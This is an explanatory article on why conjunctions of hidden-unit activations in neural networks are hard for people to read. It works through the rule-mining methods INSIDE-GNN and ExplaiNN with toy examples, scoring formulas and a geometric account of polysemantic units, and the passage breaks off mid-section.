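# Why conjunctions of hidden-unit activations are hard for people to read, and how descriptions in interpretable features help

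## What is a conjunction of hidden-unit activations?

A conjunction of hidden-unit activations is a statement that several chosen units in a neural network are active at the same time, for example "units 3, 6, 7, 9, 10 and 15 are all active". Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence, the field that tries to make trained models understandable to people, collect such statements because some of them are true almost only for inputs that the network puts in one class. However, a statement like this means nothing to a reader who does not know what each unit responds to.

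The problem took this form in work on graph neural networks, which classify molecules, proteins and other data that are themselves structured as networks. In *On GNN explanability with activation rules*, Veyrin-Forrer, Kamal and colleagues (2024) presented INSIDE-GNN, a method that searches the hidden layers of a trained graph network for these conjunctions. The 2024 date refers to the open preprint; the journal version went online in 2022.

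### Layers, units and a table of zeros and ones

A neural network transforms its input in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, applies a simple function to each sum and passes the new list on. Training sets the weights. The layers between the input and the final output are called hidden layers. The list a hidden layer produces is its activation vector, and a unit is one entry of that vector. Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022), in *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, note that other works call units neurons, filters or features, and INSIDE-GNN uses the term "components".

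The simple function is very often the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x)$$

ReLU leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A unit whose value is zero adds nothing to any weighted sum in the next layer, while a unit with a positive value contributes to every sum in which its weight is nonzero. Zero is therefore a natural threshold between "inactive" and "active". Writing 1 for every positive value and 0 for the rest turns a layer's activation vectors into a table with one column per unit, called the activation matrix.

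This step, called binarisation, discards the size of each activation, so 0.1 and 0.4 both become 1. Raj and Mileo, in *ActiMine-GNN*, an October 2025 workshop paper that builds on the same kind of table, accept this loss for three reasons. The scale of activations varies arbitrarily between layers and between graphs, yes-or-no entries give clear rule conditions, and fast algorithms already exist for finding sets of items that often occur together. They treat zero as one of several possible thresholds and choose each unit's threshold using validation data, which are examples held back from training.

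### What a row stands for in a graph network

A graph consists of nodes and edges that link pairs of nodes. In a molecule, the atoms are the nodes and the bonds are the edges. A graph neural network computes a separate activation vector for each node, so a unit has one value per node. The activation matrix therefore has one row for every node in every graph in the dataset.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, describe a layer of such a network as two operations: it aggregates the vectors of a node's neighbours, and it combines the aggregate with the node's own vector. INSIDE-GNN works on graph convolutional networks, the design of Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, where a single weighted sum does both:

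$$h_v^{\ell} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_\ell \sum_{w \in N(v)} \frac{e_{w,v}}{\sqrt{d_v d_w}}\, h_w^{\ell-1}\right)$$

Here $h_v^{\ell}$ is the vector of node $v$ at layer $\ell$, and $N(v)$ contains $v$ and its neighbours. The edge between $w$ and $v$ has weight $e_{w,v}$, and $d_v$ is the sum of the edge weights at $v$. The weights learned in training are in $W_\ell$. The starting vector $h_v^0$ encodes only the node's label, such as "carbon".

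At layer 1, a node's vector depends on its own label and those of its neighbours. At layer 2, it also depends on the neighbours' layer-1 vectors, which already contain information about the neighbours' neighbours. After $\ell$ layers, the vector depends on the labels of all nodes within $\ell$ steps and on no label farther away. That part of the graph is the node's ego-graph of radius $\ell$, so a row of the activation matrix at layer 3 describes a node and its surroundings up to three steps away.

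The description is a summary and can lose information. Xu and colleagues show that a layer which averages over neighbours keeps the proportions of the different kinds of neighbour but not their number. Two different ego-graphs can therefore have the same vector, and no conjunction of units will tell them apart. The network classifies a whole graph by pooling the vectors of all the graph's nodes, for instance by adding them up, and classifying the result.

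### Patterns, rules and support

An activation pattern is a conjunction which states that every unit in a chosen set is active. Its support is the set of inputs, or parts of inputs, on which the statement is true. If $N_i$ stands for everything that activates unit $i$, the support of the pattern with unit set $M$ is the overlap

$$\bigcap_{i \in M} N_i$$

Adding a unit to $M$ adds a condition, so the support can shrink or stay the same but cannot grow. An activation rule, written $A \to c$, pairs a pattern $A$ with the network decision $c$ that it tends to accompany. The arrow denotes an association, which does not by itself show that the active units caused the decision.

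Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues illustrate the definitions with four small graphs and a network whose third layer has six units. The network assigns $G_1$ and $G_2$ to class $c^1$, and $G_3$ and $G_4$ to class $c^0$. At node 1 of $G_1$, the six units have values 0.1, 0.2, 0, 0, 0 and 0.3, which become the row 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1 in the activation matrix. Each cell in the table below lists the active units at one node, which are those with a 1 in the matrix.

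| Graph | Decision | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 | Node 5 | Node 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $G_1$ | $c^1$ | 1, 2, 6 | 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 6 | 2, 6 | 3, 5 | (no node) |
| $G_2$ | $c^1$ | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 3, 5, 6 | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 3, 5 | 3, 5, 6 | (no node) |
| $G_3$ | $c^0$ | none | 2, 3, 5, 6 | 4, 5 | 5 | 2, 5, 6 | (no node) |
| $G_4$ | $c^0$ | 2, 6 | 3, 4, 5 | 2, 6 | 2, 6 | 3, 5 | 2 |

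The pattern "units 1 and 6 are active", written as the vector (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1), holds at nodes 1 and 3 of $G_1$ and at node 2 of $G_2$, but nowhere in $G_3$ or $G_4$. The zeros in the vector mean "no requirement". If they meant "inactive", the pattern would hold at no node, because each of these three nodes has at least one other active unit.

Papers differ in how they measure a rule's support. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues count the graphs that have the decision named in the rule and contain at least one matching node, so for them the support of the rule "units 1 and 6 active → $c^1$" is $\{G_1, G_2\}$. Raj and Mileo instead use the share of nodes that match, which here would be 3 out of 21.

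The example helps in learning the definitions but does little to show why conjunctions are useful. Unit 1 alone already separates the classes, because it is active at five nodes, all in $G_1$ and $G_2$. Unit 6 is active somewhere in all four graphs, and adding it to unit 1 only reduces the five nodes to three.

The same table contains a better example. Unit 2 is active in $G_1$, $G_3$ and $G_4$, and unit 5 is active in every graph, so neither unit alone identifies a class. The two are active together only at nodes 2 and 5 of $G_3$, a graph of class $c^0$. However, the pattern does not occur in $G_4$, which belongs to the same class.

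Which nodes match a pattern also depends on the threshold. If a unit counted as active only above 0.15, the pattern "units 1 and 6" would match only node 3 in $G_1$ and would no longer match any node in $G_2$.

### The language of conjunctions

A pattern language is the set of all patterns that a vocabulary and its rules of combination can express. In INSIDE-GNN, the vocabulary is "unit 1 is active", "unit 2 is active" and so on, and the only way to combine these terms is "and". Six units give $2^6 - 1 = 63$ patterns with at least one unit. The networks in the INSIDE-GNN experiments have 20 units per layer, which gives 1,048,575 patterns, and a search has to pick a few useful ones from these.

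Different patterns can also have the same support. In the toy table, unit 5 is active wherever unit 3 is, so the patterns "unit 3" and "units 3 and 5" pick out the same nodes.

Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues call this the simplest pattern language for an activation matrix and name two extensions for later work. One is negation, which would allow terms such as "unit 4 is inactive". Each unit could then be required active, required inactive or left free, so 20 units would allow about 3.5 billion combinations. The other is counting the nodes at which a pattern holds. Raj and Mileo use such counts in their rules, with conditions such as "this pattern holds at one node or more, and so does that one".

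In the mathematics of neural networks, "activation pattern" has a stricter meaning. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) defines it as an assignment of "on" or "off" to every neuron in the network. The network computes a single linear function on the inputs that share an activation pattern.

Complete assignments are usually too fine for describing what a layer detects. The 21 nodes of the toy table show 13 different complete rows, eight of which occur at one node only. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, make the same point in general terms. A single neuron can cover several unrelated concepts, a full on/off assignment can cover too little, and a chosen set of neurons with the others left free lies in between. (They use the word "unit" for the set. Here a unit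 is always a single neuron.)

### Why sets of units

Fong and Vedaldi (2018) argue in *Net2Vec* that at least some concepts must correspond to combinations of units, because a layer usually has far fewer units than there are concepts a network may need to interpret a complex scene. This is a reason not to rely on studying units one at a time, a simpler approach that many researchers have taken.

Fong and Vedaldi tested this mainly on AlexNet, an image classifier, using over 60,000 images in which people had marked 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. For each concept they compared the best single filter (a unit of an image network) with a learned weighted combination of filters. The combinations did better on average, and for some colours up to four times better. The number of filters needed varied by type of concept. When the task was to mark the pixels that belong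 to a concept, performance in AlexNet's last convolutional layer peaked at 8 filters for materials and object parts, 16 for whole objects and 128 for colours. They also found that some filters help encode several concepts.

These results show that one unit is often too few. They do not show that several units should be joined with "and", because a weighted sum lets a strong response from one filter make up for a weak response from another, and a conjunction does not. Bäuerle and colleagues give an example closer to a conjunction, in which the features animal, legs and stripes together form a zebra concept. However, their method clusters inputs by their whole activation profile and does not look for sets of units that must all be on.

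Zhang and colleagues give a geometric argument for conjunctions. They work with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a layer's activations as a few active entries from a large learned dictionary, but the argument applies to any layer of ReLU units. Each unit is active on one side of a flat boundary in the space of its input vectors, so one unit can isolate a concept only if a single flat boundary separates all the concept's examples from everything else. A conjunction covers only the region where the active sides of several units overlap, so it can isolate a cluster of examples that is surrounded by other data.

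There is a limit to what fencing can do. The overlap is always convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. If $C$ is the set of examples and $D$ the set of non-examples, a finite conjunction can separate them exactly when

$$\mathrm{Conv}(C) \cap \overline{D} = \varnothing$$

where $\mathrm{Conv}(C)$ is the smallest convex region around the examples and $\overline{D}$ is $D$ together with its limit points. When non-examples lie in between the examples, no number of extra units will remove them. The theorem also concerns which units could exist. Whether training produces them is a separate matter.

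Sets of units can also stand for more concepts than single units can. Twenty units taken singly can stand for at most 20 concepts, while sets of one or two of those units can stand for at most 210. Zhang and colleagues warn that such counts are upper limits, since different sets can have the same support, as with units 3 and 5 in the toy table.

### What researchers hope to learn

Most methods for explaining graph networks start from the final decision. They either mark the nodes or edges of one input graph that seem to have mattered, or construct a graph that the network assigns to a given class with high confidence. *What Does My GNN Really Capture?* (2022), a companion paper to INSIDE-GNN, argues that this is not enough to understand how a model builds its decision, and that the hidden layers should be described too. It gives the example of a scientist whose network predicts accurately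 on the graphs under study. The network must have captured some informative features of those graphs, and knowing them could teach the scientist something new about the field.

Accuracy does not always lead to insight, because a network may predict well due to a quirk in the dataset. Even then, an account of what its layers detect would be useful, since it could reveal the quirk.

Veyrin-Forrer, Kamal and colleagues (2022), in *In pursuit of the hidden features of GNN's internal representations*, describe the activation matrix as the trace of the process by which the network classifies graphs. They reason that a network that classifies well has identified key characteristics of the graphs, but nobody can read those characteristics directly off the matrix. Activation rules reduce the matrix to a short list of statements, some of which separate the classes very well.

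The pattern quoted at the start of this section comes from a network trained on BA2, a set of 1,000 artificial graphs. Half of the graphs contain a five-node "house" and half contain a five-node ring. Units 3, 6, 7, 9, 10 and 15 are active together in 474 of the graphs that the network assigns to the house class and in only 16 of the others. A person can't learn anything about houses or rings from reading these six unit numbers.

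In the conclusion of the INSIDE-GNN article, Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues write that people cannot easily interpret the rules "because of the pattern language itself", whose only terms are activated components of hidden layers. If this is the reason, a better search for patterns would not help, since every pattern it returned would be another list of unit numbers. The researchers propose to keep the patterns and describe the nodes that support them in a language whose terms people already understand.

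## How is a short list of patterns chosen from the millions possible?

The networks in the INSIDE-GNN experiments have three hidden layers, each with 1,048,575 possible patterns. Each rule links one pattern to one of two decisions, so each network allows more than six million activation rules. That is too many for a person to read, so much of the work in this field goes into deciding which few dozen to keep.

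### Why frequent patterns are too many

The oldest approach comes from the study of shopping baskets. It keeps every set of items that appears together in a large enough share of the baskets. It rates a rule by its confidence, which is the share of baskets containing the rule's left-hand side that also contain its right-hand side. *Mining Mid-level Visual Patterns with Deep CNN Activations* (2015), which applies this approach to image networks, gives an example with five baskets. Items 1 and 4 appear together in four of them, a share of 0.8. Two of those four also contain item 3, so the rule "items 1 and 4 → item 3" has confidence 0.5. In a hidden layer, each unit is an item and each row of the activation matrix is a basket.

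If a set of units is often active together, so is every subset of it. Units 3, 6, 7, 9, 10 and 15, the "house" pattern from the artificial BA2 graphs, are active together in 490 of the 1,000 graphs. Each of the 63 non-empty subsets of these six units is therefore active in at least 490 graphs, so a search for all patterns that frequent returns at least 63 when one would be enough. A pattern of ten units has 1,023 such subsets. Data miners call this the pattern explosion. Raising the frequency threshold shortens the list, but it tends to keep units that are active in almost every graph and drop rarer patterns that separate the classes.

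Statistical tests do not solve the problem either. In the doctoral thesis *more than the sum of its parts*, Fischer (2022) filled tables of 10,000 rows and 100 columns with random zeros and ones, so they contained no real patterns. Kingfisher, a method that looks for statistically significant rules, and Hyper+, which looks for frequent patterns and tolerates noise, still returned up to millions of results. GRAB, a method that scores a whole set of rules at once, correctly returned none. On real census records for 10,830 people, GRAB returned 27 rules, while three other methods returned about 9,000, 26,000 and 68 million.

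*Deep Logic Networks* (Tran and d'Avila Garcez, 2018) was an earlier attempt to extract rules from neural networks. *What's in the Box?* (Fischer, Oláh and Vreeken, 2021) and Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues both criticize it as a search for association rules that ends in a pattern explosion.

The criticism fits frequent-pattern mining in general better than it fits this work. Tran and d'Avila Garcez studied deep belief networks, which are stacks of two-layer networks trained one at a time, and they did not count how often units are active together. They read one rule for each hidden unit directly from its weights, for example

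$$1.5 : h \leftrightarrow x_1 \wedge \neg x_2 \wedge x_3$$

This rule links hidden unit $h$ to inputs 1 and 3 being on and input 2 being off, with a confidence value of 1.5, which is a weight and is unrelated to the confidence of a shopping rule. The algorithm sets this value to the average size of the weights in the rule, drops any input whose weight is no more than half that average, and repeats until nothing changes. Each hidden unit gets one rule, so a layer of 500 units yields 500 rules. That is still a lot to read, but the number of rules grows with the number of units, not with the number of subsets of units.

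### How INSIDE-GNN measures surprise

INSIDE-GNN scores a pattern by how surprising it is to find its units active together. Surprise depends on what one already knows, so the method starts with an explicit model of that knowledge.

The background model starts with only the totals of the activation matrix, which are the number of nodes that activate each unit and the number of units that each node activates. In the toy table of four graphs, unit 5 is active at 13 of the 21 nodes and unit 1 at only five. The model gives every cell of the matrix a probability of containing a 1, so that the expected totals match the real ones. Many sets of probabilities would do this, and INSIDE-GNN uses the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most uncertainty, because any other would assume something that the totals do not support.

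The next step turns probabilities into bits. An event with probability $p$ carries $-\log_2 p$ bits of information, which is 1 bit for a probability of one half, 2 bits for one quarter and nothing for a certainty. The information content of a rule is

$$\mathrm{IC}(A \to c) = \sum_{G \in \mathrm{Supp}(A \to c)} \max_{v} \sum_{k \in A} -\log_2 P(v,k)$$

where $P(v,k)$ is the background probability that unit $k$ is active at node $v$. For each graph that supports the rule, the formula adds up the bits for the pattern's units at a matching node. If several nodes match, it uses the most surprising one.

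A long pattern collects more bits simply by naming more units. To offset this, INSIDE-GNN divides the information content by a description length:

$$\mathrm{DL}(A \to c) = 0.6\,|A| + 1$$

Here $|A|$ is the number of units in the pattern. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues describe the 0.6 as the effort a user needs to take in each unit, and they chose it to slightly favor shorter patterns. The six-unit house pattern has a description length of 4.6.

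The toy rule "units 1 and 6 active → $c^1$" shows the arithmetic. Two graphs support it. In the published background model, units 1 and 6 have probabilities 0.72 and 0.34 at the matching node of $G_1$, and 0.99 and 0.47 at that of $G_2$. The information content is

$$-\log_2 0.72 - \log_2 0.34 - \log_2 0.99 - \log_2 0.47 \approx 3.13 \text{ bits}$$

The description length of two units is 2.2, and $3.13 / 2.2 \approx 1.42$.

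INSIDE-GNN computes this ratio separately for the graphs that the network puts in class $c$ and for the others, and subtracts:

$$\mathrm{score}(A \to c) = \omega_c\,\frac{\mathrm{IC}_c}{\mathrm{DL}} - \omega_{\text{other}}\,\frac{\mathrm{IC}_{\text{other}}}{\mathrm{DL}}$$

The weights $\omega$ compensate for classes of unequal size. If the network puts 400 molecules in one class and 1,600 in the other, the smaller class has weight 4 and the larger has weight 1. In the toy example, the classes are the same size and the pattern never occurs in class $c^0$, so the final score is $1.42 - 0 = 1.42$.

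However, the published probabilities look misaligned. Unit 1 is active at only five nodes, so 0.72 and 0.99 are much too high for it. The columns seem to be ordered by activity, from the most active unit to the least, rather than by unit number. Reading them by activity raises the example's score to about 1.75 but doesn't change the method.

On either reading, the pair of units scores higher than unit 1 alone, even though unit 1 separates the toy classes perfectly by itself. Unit 1 alone scores about 0.31 or 1.63. Adding unit 6 makes the coincidence less likely, and at 0.6 per unit, the extra surprise outweighs the extra length. A high-scoring pattern can therefore include units that aren't needed to tell the classes apart.

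### Finding one rule, then the next

After INSIDE-GNN finds the highest-scoring rule, it adds the rule to the background model by setting the probability of each of the rule's units to 1 at every node that matches the pattern. Since $-\log_2 1 = 0$, the same rule now carries no information. Similar rules also score lower, which is how the method avoids the 63 near-copies of one pattern. For example, after the update, the pattern "units 1, 2 and 6" would gain information only from unit 2 at the nodes of $G_1$ where the pattern holds, while its description length would still be 2.8.

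Finding the best rule in each round still means searching about a million combinations. The search builds patterns one unit at a time, and at each step it either includes the next unit or excludes it from all later patterns in that branch. It also merges duplicates by immediately adding any unit that doesn't change which graphs of the class support the pattern. For example, "unit 1" and "units 1 and 6" both have the support $\{G_1, G_2\}$, so the search keeps only the longer pattern.

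Branch and bound shortens the search the most. For each partial pattern, INSIDE-GNN computes an upper bound on the score of any pattern that extends it. It deliberately overestimates by counting the information from every unit that could still be added, over all the graphs of the class that currently support the pattern, while dividing by the pattern's current, shorter length. It then subtracts the smallest penalty that the other class could contribute. If the bound is below the best score found so far, the search can skip every extension of the pattern without missing a better one.

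The rounds continue until the method has ten rules for a given layer and class, or until the best remaining score falls below 10. A network with three layers and two classes can therefore have at most 60 rules. The results below come from Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues' search on six datasets. The number of nodes is the number of graphs multiplied by their average size.

| Dataset | Nodes (approx.) | Run time | Rules kept | Agreement of a decision tree with the network |
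|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA2 (artificial graphs) | 25,000 | 3 minutes | 20 | 0.98 |
| Aids (molecules) | 31,000 | 1 hour 26 minutes | 60 | 0.96 |
| BBBP (molecules) | 39,000 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 60 | 0.89 |
| Proteins | 43,000 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 29 | 0.87 |
| Mutagen (molecules) | 131,000 | 11 hours 39 minutes | 60 | 0.87 |
| DD (proteins) | 313,000 | 59 hours | 47 | 0.86 |

Run time rises with the number of nodes, from three minutes to about two and a half days, but the search needs to run only once for each trained network. On the three molecule datasets, the list reached its cap of 60 rules, so more rules may have scored above 10. That threshold is low for a large dataset. If the weights are 1, a single unit with background probability 0.5 reaches it by being active in 16 graphs of one class and none of the other.

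The last column shows how much of the network's behaviour the short list preserves. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues counted the nodes in each graph that match each rule, and trained a decision tree to predict the network's output from these counts alone. The tree agreed with the network on 86% to 98% of test graphs. Some of this agreement is easy to reach, since about 80% of the Aids molecules and 76% of the BBBP molecules belong to one class. The researchers also measured fidelity, which is how often removing the part of a graph that a rule picks out changes the network's decision.

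Some rules on the list cover similar shares of both classes. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues interpret these rules as general properties of the graphs, and point out that the number of nodes matching such a rule can still separate the classes. The rules whose presence alone best separates the classes come from the last layer.

### ExplaiNN and the cost of sending a table

INSIDE-GNN treats each layer separately and ties each pattern to a decision. Fischer and colleagues designed ExplaiNN to trace how groups of units in one layer relate to groups in the next. It looks for rules $X \to Y$, where $X$ and $Y$ are sets of units from different layers, meaning that the units in $Y$ are usually active when those in $X$ are. The search starts at the output, with class labels in $X$ and units of the last hidden layer in $Y$. It then uses those groups of hidden units as the left-hand sides of rules about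 the layer before, and so on. The arrows therefore point opposite to the direction in which the network computes.

ExplaiNN selects rules by the principle of minimum description length. Suppose that someone has to send the table of zeros and ones to another person without losing any of it. They may first send some rules, which take up space but can make the rest of the message shorter. The best set of rules $M$ for data $D$ is the one that minimises

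$$L(M) + L(D \mid M)$$

where $L(M)$ is the number of bits needed to send the rules and $L(D \mid M)$ is the number needed to send the data with the help of the rules.

The supplement, *Exploring the Inner Life of Neural Networks with Robust Rules*, works through an example table with 100 rows and four items, A, B, C and D. Item A occurs in 40 rows, and B and C both occur in 30 of those. The rule "A → B and C" is worth adding if it shortens the description of the table by more than the length of the rule itself.

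| What the sender transmits | Bits without the rule | Bits with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The 40 rows that contain A | 93.47 | 93.47 |
| The 30 of those rows that contain both B and C | (not needed) | 29.66 |
| Other rows with B (35 without the rule, 5 with it) | 89.82 | 26.17 |
| Other rows with C (33 without the rule, 3 with it) | 87.93 | 17.30 |
| The 35 rows that contain D | 89.82 | 89.82 |
| Item frequencies, and the rule itself | 14.88 | 28.02 |
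| **Total** | **375.92** | **284.44** |

The rule adds about 13 bits to the last row and saves about 105 elsewhere. A near-copy of it would add a similar number of bits and save few or none, because the message already covers those rows. Redundant rules therefore drop out without a separate update step, and so do most accidental regularities. GRAB, which returned no rules for random tables, uses the same principle.

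### Why strict conjunctions were not enough

GRAB allows missing items on the right-hand side of a rule but requires every item on the left to be present. Fischer and colleagues found this too restrictive for neural networks, for two reasons.

Noise is one difficulty, because a strict conjunction fails if a single unit is off. Suppose five units respond to some feature, and each is active in 90% of the cases where the feature is present, independently of the others. All five are then active together in only 59% of those cases, but at least four are active in 92%. ExplaiNN therefore allows conditions of the form "at least $k$ of these units" on both sides of a rule. When a rule holds only approximately, the sender also has to transmit corrections, which add bits to the message. The method tries the possible values of $k$ and keeps the one that gives the shortest total message.

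The other reason is that class labels exclude each other. An image classifier gives each image one label, so the conjunction "Siberian husky and malamute" has no support. Finding units used for both breeds requires "husky or malamute", which is the same as "at least one of these labels". Setting $k$ to 1 gives "or", setting it to the size of the group gives "and", and values in between tolerate different amounts of noise.

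This flexibility makes an exhaustive search impractical. Two layers of 20 units allow $2^{40}$ pairs of unit sets, about a trillion, even before counting the values of $k$ or the ways to combine rules into a list. ExplaiNN therefore uses a heuristic. For each right-hand unit, it ranks the left-hand units or labels by how often the right-hand unit is active when they are, and tests groups from the top of the ranking. It then merges rules with similar left-hand sides as long as doing so shortens the total message. The resulting set is not guaranteed to be the best possible. The search took minutes on small networks and up to six hours on large ones, and returned between a few hundred and 3,000 rules, which is a short list only compared with the number of possible rules.

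### What ExplaiNN found in image networks

Fischer and colleagues first tested ExplaiNN on artificial tables in which they had hidden between 10 and 500 rules. It recovered most of the rules and still did well when the tables contained almost as much noise as signal.

They then trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits. Here the rules linked digits to positions within a filter's output, and some rules covered several digits. One group of positions responded to the stroke at the top left of both 4 and 9. In another filter, one group responded to the top stroke of 0, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9, which suggested that the filter detects horizontal edges. Averaging the filter's activations for each digit did not reveal this, because the averages mostly showed the digit itself.

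The larger experiments used VGG-S, a network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. One rule linked seven dog breeds, including the pug, Pekinese and Shih-Tzu, to five units in the last hidden layer. To find out what the units had in common, Fischer and colleagues generated an image designed to activate all five together. It resembled the flat face typical of these breeds. Images generated for each unit separately showed little that was recognisable.

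Most of the interpretations use both the class names on the left of the rule and a joint image for the units on the right. The image for units shared by huskies and malamutes had features of both breeds. The image for units linked only to huskies had a sharper head, and the one for units linked only to malamutes had fluffier fur. Three rules for Great Danes corresponded to three types of coat, which a single image for the whole class had blurred together. Other rules linked viaducts with triumphal arches, and several red-beaked birds with one another.

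The method also revealed a possible flaw in the network. A chain of rules for a group of dog breeds passed through two layers whose joint images showed animals from the side. Fischer and colleagues took this as a sign of overfitting, because side views are common among the training photographs of these dogs.

Some interpretations are less certain. One rule linked the jackfruit and the squirrel monkey to the same two units, and Fischer and colleagues explain this by the resemblance between the fruit and the top of the monkey's head. They may be right, but they acknowledge that such images leave room for interpretation, and a person given both names and a blurry image can usually find some resemblance. The images for GoogLeNet, a different network, were harder to read, which Fischer and colleagues attribute to the method that generated the images rather than to the rules.

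Fischer and colleagues got clearer results from a test that does not depend on images. For each class, they set to zero the weights connecting it to the units in its rules. Accuracy on that class fell to zero in most cases, and fell much further than when they removed the same number of randomly chosen weights. The network often predicted a closely related class instead, such as "dumbbell" for a barbell or "monastery" for a palace. This is good evidence that the network needs these units to recognise the class. However, random weights are an easy comparison, since many of them may matter little. Removing the largest weights would have shown whether the rules add any information beyond the weights themselves.

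The last experiment compared VGG-S with a version trained further to recognise 102 kinds of flower. The groups of units that ExplaiNN found in the flower network produced almost the same images in the original network, with slightly weaker colours. Based on how similar the images look, Fischer and colleagues conclude that the further training mostly rerouted existing features and created few new ones.

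### A short pattern can still be meaningless

Both methods penalize longer patterns. INSIDE-GNN adds a penalty of 0.6 for every unit. In ExplaiNN the penalty depends on how common an item is, so naming A, B and C in the worked example takes 1.84, 2.03 and 2.12 bits. Neither penalty depends on whether a person can tell what a unit responds to, so a unit that detects dog faces is penalized as much as an equally common unit that nobody can make sense of.

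Tran and d'Avila Garcez give an example in which the right answer is known. They trained a small network on a relation between three true-or-false values, in which the third is true when exactly one of the other two is. From this network they extracted a single rule for the third value:

$$5.720 : x_3 \leftrightarrow h_1 \wedge h_2 \wedge h_3 \wedge \neg h_4 \wedge h_5 \wedge h_6 \wedge h_7 \wedge \neg h_8 \wedge \neg h_9 \wedge \neg h_{10}$$

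The list has only one entry, but to recognise "exactly one of the two" in it, a reader has to look up ten more rules that give the meaning of each hidden unit in terms of the inputs.

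## Why can a person not read the pattern?

Tran and d'Avila Garcez could define each of the ten hidden units in their rule in terms of the inputs. The units of a three-layer graph network have no such definitions, so a reader of "units 3, 6, 7, 9, 10 and 15 are all active" would have to work out what each unit responds to. Several separate obstacles make this difficult, and removing one often leaves the others.

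### The numbers are arbitrary

A unit's number is only its position in the activation vector. Reordering the units of a hidden layer, along with their weights, doesn't change what the network computes.

To see this, let $P$ be a permutation matrix, which puts the entries of a vector in a new order. ReLU treats each entry separately, so it makes no difference whether the reordering comes before or after it. Suppose someone replaces a layer's weights $W_\ell$ with $PW_\ell$, which reorders its units, and the next layer's weights $W_{\ell+1}$ with $W_{\ell+1}P^\top$, which expects them in the new order. For any input $s$ to the layer,

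$$W_{\ell+1}P^\top\,\mathrm{ReLU}(PW_\ell s) = W_{\ell+1}P^\top P\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_\ell s) = W_{\ell+1}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_\ell s)$$

because $P^\top P$ restores the original order. In a graph convolutional network, a sum over neighbours comes between the two layers, but it gives every unit of a neighbour the same coefficient, so the argument still holds. After the last layer, the classifier's weights can absorb the new order in the same way.

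A layer of 20 units has $20!$ possible orders, about 2.4 quintillion, and a network with three such layers has about $1.4 \times 10^{55}$ equivalent versions. In the toy table of four graphs, swapping units 1 and 4 would turn the pattern "units 1 and 6" into "units 4 and 6", but the pattern would still hold at nodes 1 and 3 of $G_1$ and node 2 of $G_2$.

Training normally starts from random weights, so nothing leads unit 3 to take on the same role in two training runs. If someone retrained the BA2 network and again found a pattern of units 3, 6, 7, 9, 10 and 15, the matching numbers would be a coincidence. The second run may also learn somewhat different features, in which case no reordering of the units makes the two networks agree exactly. One can still compare the patterns' support by counting how many of the 490 graphs that match the house pattern in one network also match a given pattern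 in the other.

Arbitrary labels alone are not a serious obstacle, since most words are arbitrary too and people learn them. If each unit had one clear meaning, a list of 20 definitions per layer would be enough to read the pattern, although every newly trained network would need its own list.

### Units that respond to several things

Many units do not seem to have one clear meaning. A polysemantic unit responds to several things that people regard as unrelated. For example, one unit in the image classifier Inception v1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars (Anthropic, 2023).

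The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has units by giving them directions that overlap only slightly. Each unit then takes part in several features, which makes it polysemantic. However, the Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that units can be polysemantic without superposition, for example when the features are at right angles to each other but not aligned with individual units.

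A layer with two units and two features is enough to show this. Let $a$ be the strength of "cat" and $b$ the strength of "car", and suppose the units compute

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b)$$

Unit 1 responds to both cats and cars, even though there are as many units as features, enough for each feature to have its own. If a picture contains only one of the two, "units 1 and 2 are active" means "cat", and "unit 1 is active and unit 2 is inactive" means "car". INSIDE-GNN's language cannot express the pattern for "car" because it has no negation.

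A conjunction of polysemantic units can still have a single meaning. If one unit responds to cat faces and car fronts, and another to cat faces and teapots, the inputs that activate both will mostly be cat faces. A commenter on *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* similarly suggested that pictures of sunny days all put some subset of units in the same state. The author replied that small regions of activation may have one meaning even where a whole direction does not.

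In the cat example, a reader who knew what both units respond to could still find the meaning by looking for the overlap. This is harder when the things each unit responds to have no obvious theme.

### The geometry of a fenced-in concept

Zhang and colleagues explain how this happens. The active side of a ReLU unit's flat boundary, called a half-space, contains the points where $w \cdot x + b > 0$. In two dimensions the boundary is a straight line. Imagine a map with coordinates $x$ and $y$ and five equally large groups of data points, each within distance 1 of its middle. The concept to be found is the centre group, around the point (5, 5). The other groups lie to the west at (2, 5), the east at (8, 5), the south at (5, 2) and the north at (5, 8). Six units are available:

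| Unit | Active where | Groups that activate it |
|---|---|---|
| A | $x > 3.5$ | centre, east, south, north |
| B | $x < 6.5$ | centre, west, south, north |
| C | $y > 3.5$ | centre, west, east, north |
| D | $y < 6.5$ | centre, west, east, south |
| E | $x + y > 8.5$ | centre, east, north |
| F | $x + y < 11.5$ | centre, west, south |

No single unit can be active for the centre group alone. The centre lies between west and east, and if two points are on the inactive side of a unit's line, so is everything between them. A unit that is inactive for both west and east is therefore inactive for the centre too.

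Only the central group activates all four units, A, B, C and D. Unit A excludes the western group from this pattern, but a person who studied it alone would see it activate for the other four groups and might call it polysemantic or useless.

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, measures the gain from each added unit. Unit A is active on every point in the centre group, but only a quarter of the points that activate it are in that group, so its F1 is 0.4. Adding B raises F1 to 0.5, then adding C raises it to 0.67 and adding D raises it to 1.

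The general condition for a single unit, with $C$ for the concept's examples and $D$ for the non-examples, is

$$\mathrm{Conv}(C) \cap \overline{\mathrm{Conv}(D)} = \varnothing$$

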